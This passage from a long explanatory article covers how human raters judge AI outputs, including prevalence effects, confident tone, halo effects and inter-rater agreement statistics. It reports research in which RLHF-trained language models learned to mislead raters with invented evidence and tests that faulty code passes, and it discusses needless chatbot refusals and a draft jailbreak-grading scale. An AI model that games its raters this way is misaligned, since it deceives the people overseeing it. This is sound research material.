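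None of these experiments measured how prevalence affects people who read chatbot conversations. The company could measure it by hiding the same 20 overconfident answers in a batch of 40 for half of its nurses and in a batch of 400 for the other half, then comparing how many each group catches. The result would matter because failure rates vary widely between rating jobs. In the STAR exercise, raters judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech or stereotypes rule more than 40 per cent of the time, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found harm in under 1 per cent of outputs for ordinary requests.

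A nurse who moves from red-team transcripts to customers' conversations may also keep her old threshold for calling an output a failure. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of skin lesions in which the prevalence of disease and the feedback in one set of images affected decisions about the next. Telling her that failures are now rarer or more common may not be enough to change that threshold. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which errors depended on the true frequency of targets rather than on what people had been told about it, although other research found that expectations matter too.

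### Adding known failures to the queue

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Becker and colleagues had more success with extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after each response. These students caught more of the real Ts than they did in a block without extras, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. The other students saw a single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T,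 which worked about as well.

The extras have to resemble the real targets. When people searched for two different letters, the extra displays helped them more with the letter that appeared in those displays more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extras help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. If the health company plants only wrong painkiller doses, its nurses may get better at spotting wrong doses but not premature diagnoses.

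Planting enough failures also adds work. The scattered Ts raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in a queue of 1,000 answers of which 10 are failures, the company would need to add 320 known failures, making the queue almost a third longer. The method isn't clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen everything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that an earlier version, with bursts of common targets, helped people find more of the rare ones but also increased false alarms.

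Rewards can also reduce the effect, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found. This fits the arithmetic above, since a rater who is offered a bonus for catching a rare failure loses more by missing one. A bonus for every flag would be a bad idea, because she could earn it by flagging everything.

Pooling several people's judgements does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that individual annotators missed more targets as these became rarer, and that combining their judgements usually reduced the misses. It did not help in one condition where 10 per cent of cases were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three independent raters each miss a failure 55 per cent of the time, the majority misses it 57 per cent of the time, and with nine raters the figure is 62 per cent. A company in that position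 has to change the raters' threshold for flagging a failure before paying for more raters.

### Confident wording and first impressions

A rater's judgement also depends on how an output sounds. Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving five models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

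The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The tone therefore skewed the crowdworkers' judgements. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they expected to find.

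Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may sound more assertive.

This bias is a particular problem for the health company. Its nurses are supposed to penalise confidence that the facts don't support, but a confident tone makes them less likely to notice when support is missing. Nurses know more medicine than crowdworkers, which should help, though Hosking and colleagues did not compare people with different expertise.

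In the same work, Hosking and colleagues found evidence of a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements that should be separate. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters' first impressions influence every box they tick. A rubric with ten criteria may therefore yield far fewer than ten independent pieces of information.

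They suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters, but did not test whether these help. The company could also have one nurse check the medical facts and another judge how confident the answer sounds, so that neither mark influences the other. That would double the reading time, and the company would need to test this too.

### Models trained on people's approval

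Hosking and colleagues instructed their models to sound assertive, but a model can also learn to convince raters without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters approve of convincing mistakes, this training rewards the model for making them.

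*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' judgements of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For reading comprehension, 35 people saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct answers to all 250 questions in each task.

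| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more correct. After the training, raters in one of the reading conditions did worse than chance. The raters were trying at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

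The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the output was correct, the models misled people far less often. This supports the researchers' view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

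The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. That comes close to training the model on exactly what the raters would check. The reading result with general user preferences is more worrying, because those preferences came from a public website where people compare chatbots, and nobody had designed them around these raters' habits.

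The models in these experiments are now outdated. Wen and colleagues used small models with about 7 billion parameters, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a nurse would accept a wrong answer from a current model. Better models probably make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes are easier for raters to miss.

The obvious remedy is to give people more time, but the evidence for it is indirect. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so people can evidently get them right. However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit to measure how much extra time helps. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on these models, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

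### Labels, scales and comparisons

A rating scale lets the organiser choose the threshold afterwards, instead of leaving it to the rater as a yes-or-no label does. If the nurse marks each answer from 1 (fine) to 4 (clearly overconfident), the company can count only the 4s as failures, or the 3s and 4s, or everything above 1. These three cut-offs could produce the three rows of the earlier table from a single set of ratings. Wen and colleagues similarly asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in five steps from 0 to 100 per cent, and counted anything above 50 as approval.

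A score for overall quality can also hide factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group score outputs from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A company that only collects overall scores could therefore fail to notice that a model answers everything but gets facts wrong. Asking about each kind of error separately makes such failures easier to see, though the halo effect and confident wording influence those answers too.

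Raters can also grade different aspects of one failure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Raters give 0 to 3 points each for how much capability an attacker gains, how many uses the jailbreak has, how easy it is to deploy and how easy to discover. These scores separate jailbreaks that would all be recorded as "succeeded" under a pass-or-fail label. But the scale measures gains against existing tools, so a score of 0 in 2026 may not mean the same thing in 2028. The Forum advises people not to rely on the draft yet.

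In a paired comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better or safer one. This largely removes the effect of her threshold for flagging, since she has to choose one however reluctant she is to flag. Under the same assumptions as before, a nurse with a d′ of 2.12 who sees one overconfident answer and one acceptable answer will identify the overconfident one about 93 per cent of the time. Seeing two outputs can also remind her what a better answer would look like. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, warns that people who see a text on its own may overrate it because they don't think of better alternatives.

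But the company can't use a comparison to decide whether to release its chatbot, because one answer wins even when both are dangerous. Somebody eventually has to make an absolute judgement, which again requires a threshold. Becker and colleagues describe a visual-search experiment in which asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the low-prevalence effect. The effect came back when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target. Comparisons don't protect against persuasive wording either, since the general user preferences in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paired comparisons.

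### One reply or the whole conversation

The rater's answer also depends on how much of the exchange she sees. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input may be a single message or the whole conversation up to that point. According to Business Standard, the company recommends judging complete conversations, and gives the example of a user who claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions looks harmless, but together they suggest that the user is planning a romance scam.

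Anthropic marks a model as failing a simulated conversation if it responds inappropriately at any point. This rule makes sense for harm, because four good answers don't undo a dangerous one. But it also increases false alarms if raters judge the replies one at a time. A rater who wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable replies would fail 41 per cent of harmless five-reply conversations, if the errors are independent. Anthropic would need a stricter threshold for flagging each reply, or a second reading of every failed conversation.

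Reading the whole conversation avoids some of these errors, because a later reply may show that an earlier one was reasonable. But it takes longer, and a good first reply may lead raters to judge the later ones too favourably. Anthropic bases its recommendations on its own experience of running evaluations, which is useful but doesn't show how much accuracy raters gain from seeing more of the exchange. The health company could measure this by giving some nurses single replies and others the full conversations, then comparing both sets of marks with those of clinicians who had unlimited time.

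Raters also need a way to mark down answers that are too cautious. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals as safe. But Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when a user is in crisis. Anthropic recommends measuring needless refusals alongside harmful compliance. A chatbot that told the man with the tight chest only that it couldn't discuss medical matters would pass the health company's current rubric, because it would have made no claims. The nurses need a second criterion, such as whether the answer tells him which symptoms mean he should call an ambulance.

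## Measuring agreement between raters

The health company can check whether its nurses apply a criterion the same way by having two of them rate the same 100 answers separately. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict, but it can be very misleading. Suppose each nurse flags two answers as overconfident, with no overlap between them. Their raw agreement is 96%, even though they didn't agree on any of the failures.

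### Three formulas and the data they suit

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the nurses agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each nurse flagged as many answers as she did but picked them at random. If the nurses flag shares *a* and *b* of the answers, p_e is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two nurses who each flag 2 per cent would agree 96.08 per cent of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of 96 per cent gives a kappa of −0.02, just below the 0 expected by chance.

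Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For plain categories such as "harmful" and "safe", a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1. For numerical scores, the distance is usually the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

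The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits up the variance of the scores:

ICC = S / (S + R + E)

S is the variance from real differences between items, R is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the remaining variance. Researchers who care only about how raters rank the items leave R out, which gives a "consistency" ICC instead of an "absolute agreement" one. The two can differ widely. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which used AI judges as raters, reports 0.48 for consistency and 0.28 for absolute agreement in one comparison of safety scores. The health company could use the consistency figure if it only wanted to rank several chatbots. If it has a fixed pass mark, it needs the absolute agreement figure, because a strict nurse will fail answers that a lenient nurse passes.

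*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out which coefficient fits each arrangement of raters. The table follows that scheme, with a slightly wider use for the ICC.

| Coefficient | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters mark every item, in categories without an order |
| Weighted kappa | The same two raters mark every item, on an ordered scale |
| Fleiss's kappa | Every item has the same number of ratings, raters may rotate, and the categories have no order |
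| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, gaps in the data, and categories, ranks or numbers |
| ICC | Numerical scores with roughly equal steps |

A measure of agreement that ignores the order of a scale treats small and large disagreements alike. Suppose two nurses each rate the same 100 answers from 1 to 4, give every mark 25 times, and match exactly on 60 answers. Unweighted kappa is 0.47 whether the other 40 pairs are all one point apart or all put a 1 against a 4. Alpha with squared differences is 0.84 in the first case and −0.43 in the second. Caban points out that the agreement of 0.32 from Anthropic's 2022 exercise has this weakness, because it is an unweighted Fleiss's kappa on a five-point scale. The reviewers may have agreed better than 0.32 suggests if they were usually only a point apart when they disagreed.

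### Why 90 per cent agreement can mean two things

Even with the right formula, the result depends on how common harm is. Suppose the two nurses rate two batches of 100 answers and agree on 90 in each.

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both nurses flag the answer | 5 | 45 |
| Both nurses pass it | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first nurse flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second nurse flags it | 5 | 5 |
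| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the first batch, each nurse flags 10 answers, so p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In the second batch, each flags 50 answers, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80.

The lower figure is informative for a company looking for failures, not just a quirk of the formula. When one nurse flags an answer in the first batch, the other agrees only half the time (5 of 10), compared with nine times out of ten in the second batch. If the company retrained its chatbot on one nurse's flags from the first batch, the other nurse would disagree with half of the examples.

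Kappa can fall when harmful answers become rarer, even if the nurses are as accurate as before. Suppose the two nurses have the hit rate of 80 per cent and false alarm rate of 10 per cent from the earlier example, and their errors are independent. If half the answers are harmful, their kappa is about 0.50. If 1 per cent are harmful, it is about 0.05, because they mostly raise their false alarms on different answers. A company that measures agreement on red-team transcripts, where failures are common, therefore can't assume the same kappa for customers' conversations.

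These coefficients become unreliable when almost every rating is the same. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far language models had come to recognise a user's delusions, over 449 days of conversation. Four of the models never left the lowest stage. The alphas for these models were slightly negative, although the raters agreed about them more than about any others. With so little variation, the observed and expected disagreement are both close to zero, and a few stray ratings determine the ratio between them.

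Gwet's AC1 avoids this by estimating chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters flag. That gives 0.18 for the first batch, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. But AC1 is high here mainly because the nurses agree on the safe answers, which were never in doubt. For the company's question, the plain count of 5 confirmed flags out of 10 is more useful than either coefficient.

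### What averaging does to reliability

Averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of *k* raters will be when a single rater has a reliability of ρ (rho):

R_k = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest single-rater ICC among three psychiatrists was 0.295. Real differences between items therefore account for 0.295 of the variance, and raters and error account for the other 0.705. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the variance from items unchanged and divides the rest by three, which gives 0.235. The reliability of the average is then 0.295 / (0.295 + 0.235), or about 0.56. With ten raters it would be about 0.81.

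Averaging ratings raises the ICC without making any individual rater more reliable. A published ICC of 0.81 may describe the average of ten raters who are each unreliable, so a reader needs to know whether it applies to one rater or to an average. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* reports both. On its weakest scale, the ICC is 0.51 for a single rater and 0.81 for the mean of four. The health company should use the higher figure if four nurses rate every answer and it takes the mean, but the lower one if it later gives each nurse her own queue.

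The formula also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If all the nurses overrate confidently worded answers, the average scores for those answers will be too high. This shared error also raises the measured reliability, because it looks the same as a real difference between answers.

### The CASTLE benchmark and a study of multimodal harm

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely language models answer students' questions. Ten experts each rated the same 4,000 responses, with a reported ICC of 0.87. The paper doesn't state whether this figure is for one expert or for the average of all ten, but it is almost certainly for one. If it were for the average, the ICC for a single expert would be about 0.40 by the Spearman–Brown formula. But alpha, which compares individual ratings and so should be close to the single-expert ICC, was 0.82 for the same scores, and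 the average rank correlation between pairs of experts was 0.85. With an ICC of 0.87 for one expert, the average of all ten would have a reliability of about 0.98.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found that agreement varied much more. They sent 726 attack prompts, half of them with images, to eight models and collected 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were. Alpha ranged from 0.28 for GPT-5 to 0.94 for GPT-4o.

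| | Jia and colleagues | Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge an answer to a student, given the student's profile | Judge a response to an attack |
| Five-point scale | How well the answer handles risk, emotion and the student's situation (mean of three scores) | How severe the harm would be |
| Raters | Ten experts | 17 people in the first phase, 12 in the second |
| Grouping of responses | All together, or by language | Separately for each model |
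| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.28 to 0.94 |

Several of these differences would tend to raise agreement in CASTLE. Its final score averages three marks, which removes some error. Its sample mixed responses written with and without the student's profile, which made a large difference to quality (it raised one model's average score in Chinese from 2.2 to 4.2). Raters agree more easily when items differ that much. Ford and colleagues calculated alpha within each model, which excludes the easy agreement that one model is more harmful than another. Their raters also had to predict whether harm would be "manageable" or "long-lasting", whereas CASTLE's experts could look for features of the text, such as advice on seeking help.

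The experts could also consult a lead annotator when unsure, so their ratings may not have been fully independent. Jia and colleagues report paying each expert $100, and 4,000 responses take 67 hours at one minute each, so the experts had good reason to hurry. Raters in a hurry can still agree closely if they all rely on the same surface features, such as length or a warm tone. The paper contains no evidence that the experts did this, but an ICC of 0.87 doesn't rule it out.

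The rare-harm problem could explain the low alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Raters gave its responses the lowest mark 89 per cent of the time, and alpha was 0.28, while AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales, was 0.96. But rarity can't explain all of the variation in alpha between models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest mark about 81 per cent of the time, yet their alphas were 0.94 and 0.36 respectively.

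In the remaining fifth of the ratings, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were "mildly harmful", one step from the bottom of the scale, while GPT-4o's were spread fairly evenly up to "extremely harmful". The three models with the highest alphas were also the three that most often gave a stock refusal, which is easy to recognise. So the raters could tell a refusal from a dangerous answer, but often disagreed about whether a response was harmless or slightly harmful. Ford and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in some models' responses rather than to annotator error, because most disagreements were only one step wide. Careless marking near a boundary would explain that pattern equally well.

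Their figures for exact agreement also need care. They report 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but two people assigning the five marks at random in the observed proportions would match about 80 per cent of the time. The 64 per cent figure therefore probably treats refusals as a sixth category, so it isn't comparable with raw agreement from another study.

Agreement can vary as much between two studies in the same field. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety benchmark for mental health chatbots, cites chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians who had calibrated their use of its rubric. The three psychiatrists' highest score was far lower. The two studies used different rubrics and different material, and either difference could explain the gap.

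### Rating the same answer twice

Test–retest consistency is how well a rater agrees with herself when she sees the same item again. It matters because a nurse who can't reproduce her own marks can't consistently match a colleague's. If two nurses' errors are independent, the correlation between their marks can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their test–retest correlations. If each nurse's marks correlate 0.6 with her own earlier marks, that limit is 0.6.

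The health company can measure this by putting old answers back in the queue after enough weeks for the nurses to forget them. About half of the repeats should be answers that a nurse flagged the first time, because otherwise nearly all of them will be easy passes. For example, a nurse could rate 40 such answers in March and again in May.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 16 | 12 |
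| Flagged only in March | 4 | 8 |
| Flagged only in May | 4 | 0 |
| Passed both times | 16 | 20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both nurses repeated 80 per cent of their verdicts, and both have a kappa of 0.60. Nurse A flagged 20 answers each time and changed her mind in both directions, as one would expect if some answers are borderline or she sometimes reads carelessly. Nurse B flagged 20 answers in March and 12 in May, and all her changes were from flagged to not flagged, so she has become more lenient. A clearer rubric might help Nurse A, but Nurse B needs to see some agreed examples again. The company should also correct for her drift before it concludes that the chatbot has improved since March.

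A rater can be self-consistent and still disagree with other raters, so the two need to be measured separately. Caban found four papers that had calculated an inter-rater coefficient from repeated runs of a single AI model, even though there was only one rater. Finding high consistency but low agreement is still useful, because it shows that the nurses hold stable but different standards, which telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to change.

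### More raters or more answers

With money for 1,200 ratings, the company could have one nurse read each of 1,200 answers or have ten nurses read each of 120. The right choice depends on whether it wants to evaluate the chatbot as a whole or particular answers. The table assumes that the single-rater ICC is 0.295 and that many different nurses do the rating. It shows the standard error of the chatbot's overall average (the typical size of its error) as a fraction of the standard deviation of single ratings.

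| Ratings per answer | Number of answers | Reliability of one answer's mean score | Standard error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.81 | 0.055 |

The standard error has two sources. One is the nurses' errors, which average out over all 1,200 ratings in every row. The other is the differences between answers, which average out only over the number of answers, so the estimate becomes less precise as that number falls. More answers are therefore better for estimating an overall failure rate, even when individual raters are unreliable. If the company wants to block particular answers, or to build a set of trusted labels for checking its nurses, each label has to be right, and the last row is the better use of the money.

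Having a strict rater score more answers doesn't correct for her strictness. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave a mean score of 2.47 on the main scale, while the others' means were between 2.09 and 2.21. If she had rated everything alone, the average would have been too high by the others' standards, however many conversations she read. The health company should therefore assign the answers at random to several nurses.

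The company also needs two nurses to rate some of the same answers, or it can't measure agreement. It could have 800 answers rated once and 200 rated twice, which still covers 1,000 answers. But if only 1 per cent of answers are failures, those 200 will contain about two failures. The company can add more flagged answers to those rated twice, but this makes harm more common among them and so raises kappa, as in the worked tables. It would then have to weight the results back to the original proportions before reporting them.

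### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe agreement between their raters as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, in which kappa above 0.41 is moderate and above 0.61 is substantial. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban objects that Landis and Koch's scale was meant for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. He proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released.

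Caban's tiers sensibly require more agreement when more depends on the result, but the cutoffs are still round numbers, and none of these schemes adjusts for how common harm is. By Landis and Koch's labels, the nurses in the worked tables have moderate agreement in one batch and substantial agreement in the other, even though both batches have the same ten disagreements. Sampling error can make the labels even less reliable. With 100 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75, which covers slight to substantial agreement.

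The company can test directly whether its ratings are reliable enough for its decision by checking whether different nurses' ratings lead to the same one. Suppose the release limit is still 5 per cent overconfident answers. If one nurse rates 4 per cent of the answers overconfident and another rates 7 per cent of the same answers overconfident, the release decision depends on which nurse did the rating, and no value of alpha makes that acceptable. If their figures are 1 and 2 per cent, even a low kappa may be good enough.

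### What a reliability report should contain

Reliability often goes unreported. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of them involved no rating, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. His conclusion that about 80 per cent of the papers used a coefficient badly or not at all is less secure. He and three AI models coded every paper independently. They agreed well on which coefficient a paper had used (alpha 0.83), but much less on whether it was used correctly (0.55), and their estimates of misuse ranged from 61 to 84 per cent.

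A useful report first states how many raters there were, what training they had, whether they could confer, and whether they knew which system they were judging. It then describes how the organisers chose the items and how many people rated each one. It gives the wording of the scale and how often raters used each mark, since a coefficient is hard to interpret without them. It reports the coefficient with a confidence interval and specifies the exact version used. For an ICC, this means specifying whether it applies to single or average ratings and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. For alpha, it means specifying the measure of distance. Separate results for each system and each kind of harm would show differences like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The report should also cover test–retest consistency and explain what happened to the items on which raters disagreed.

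For a simple yes-or-no rating, most of this fits into a few lines. The health company could write that two nurses, working separately and without knowing the chatbot's version, rated 100 answers drawn at random from customers' conversations. Both flagged 5, both passed 85, and each flagged 5 that the other passed, so kappa was 0.44, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.75. A third nurse decided the ten disputed answers. A reader can calculate any of the coefficients above from those four counts, but not from "90 per cent agreement" alone.

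## Why raters disagree and how their judgements are combined

A third nurse settled the ten disputed answers in that report, but her verdicts don't explain why the other two disagreed. Suppose that in one of the ten, a man writes that his father has been dizzy since Tuesday, and the chatbot replies that the father probably has an inner-ear problem that will clear up. One nurse flags the answer as overconfident and the other accepts it.

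The nurse who passed it may have been skimming. The two raters may read the rubric differently, because it doesn't settle whether "probably" is enough of a hedge. One may be picturing a healthy father of 50 and the other a father of 80 with heart disease. Or they may agree on all of this but differ about how many families the chatbot should alarm to avoid missing one stroke. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, makes similar distinctions. It uses "impossibility" for cases like the unknown father, where the data don't contain enough information to determine the label.

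### Telling the causes apart

The company can often find the cause by changing one thing and checking whether the nurses still disagree.

| Cause | Observation that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater withdraws her mark when she sees it again | Feedback and rechecking |
| Unclear rubric | Raters state the rule differently, and agree once someone settles its meaning | Rewrite the rubric |
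| Missing context | Raters imagine different users, and agree once they have the same facts | Add the facts, or allow "can't tell" |
| Different values or professional frameworks | Raters share the facts and the reading of the rule, stand by their marks and still differ | Decide whose standard applies |

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a test for labelling mistakes. Annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then judged the labels and explanations in a second round. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it no longer endorsed any of their own explanations for it. Annotators also judged each other's explanations, which may have persuaded some of them to change their minds.

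Clarifying the rubric may raise agreement without showing why raters disagreed. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which some people said whether they personally found posts hateful and others applied detailed guidelines. Kappa was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with the guidelines, and 0.15 in a control group given little instruction. The guidelines may have cleared up confusion about what "hateful" means, or they may have got people with different opinions to apply the same rule. Once the nurses agree, the company can ask each of them whether she would have chosen that rule herself.

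Missing context is easier to test as a cause of disagreement when someone knows the missing fact. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed. A rater needs to know who wrote the post to judge whether it is hate speech.

Different values are the hardest cause of disagreement to establish, because people usually infer them when nothing else has resolved it. A successful prediction would be better evidence. For example, if a nurse says before she starts rating that she would rather send ten people to hospital needlessly than miss one stroke, we would expect her to be stricter than her colleagues about dizziness and chest pain, but not about mild rashes.

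### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues argue that different professional frameworks explain the low agreement among the three psychiatrists in their study. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. The messages covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, at three levels of severity and three of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 responses.

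The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then separately rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Afterwards, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
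|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
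| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot states its limits and recommends professional help. Alpha was negative for four factors, but boundaries was the only one whose 95 per cent interval lay entirely below zero.

Jafari and colleagues also report that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured the average distance between each response's three marks and their mean. This distance was 0.598 of a point for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Even the largest of these figures is modest, since the distance is 0.44 when two raters agree and the third is one point away, and 0.67 for marks of 3, 4 and 5.

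Reinforcing hallucinations, which scored 0.602, was slightly more disputed than suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022), but these were two of the most extreme of ten categories, and a gap that size is more likely to appear by chance when there are 45 possible pairs. The individual responses are better evidence that suicide was especially disputed, because seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, and we would expect only two if disagreement were spread evenly.

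In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and didn't penalise unhelpfulness much. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold response could fail. C emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which better calibration could not reconcile.

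### How strong the case for principled disagreement is

The disagreement over boundaries seems to come at least partly from the rubric. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. The scale has no obvious mark for a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, which is consistent with judging by whether there was a disclaimer, while rater A gave 170 of them a 4, which is consistent with judging by whether the response recommended professional care.

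The psychiatrists might have agreed very closely on two yes-or-no questions: whether the chatbot says it is an AI and whether it gives a diagnosis. They could still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, and that would have been much clearer evidence of a difference in values.

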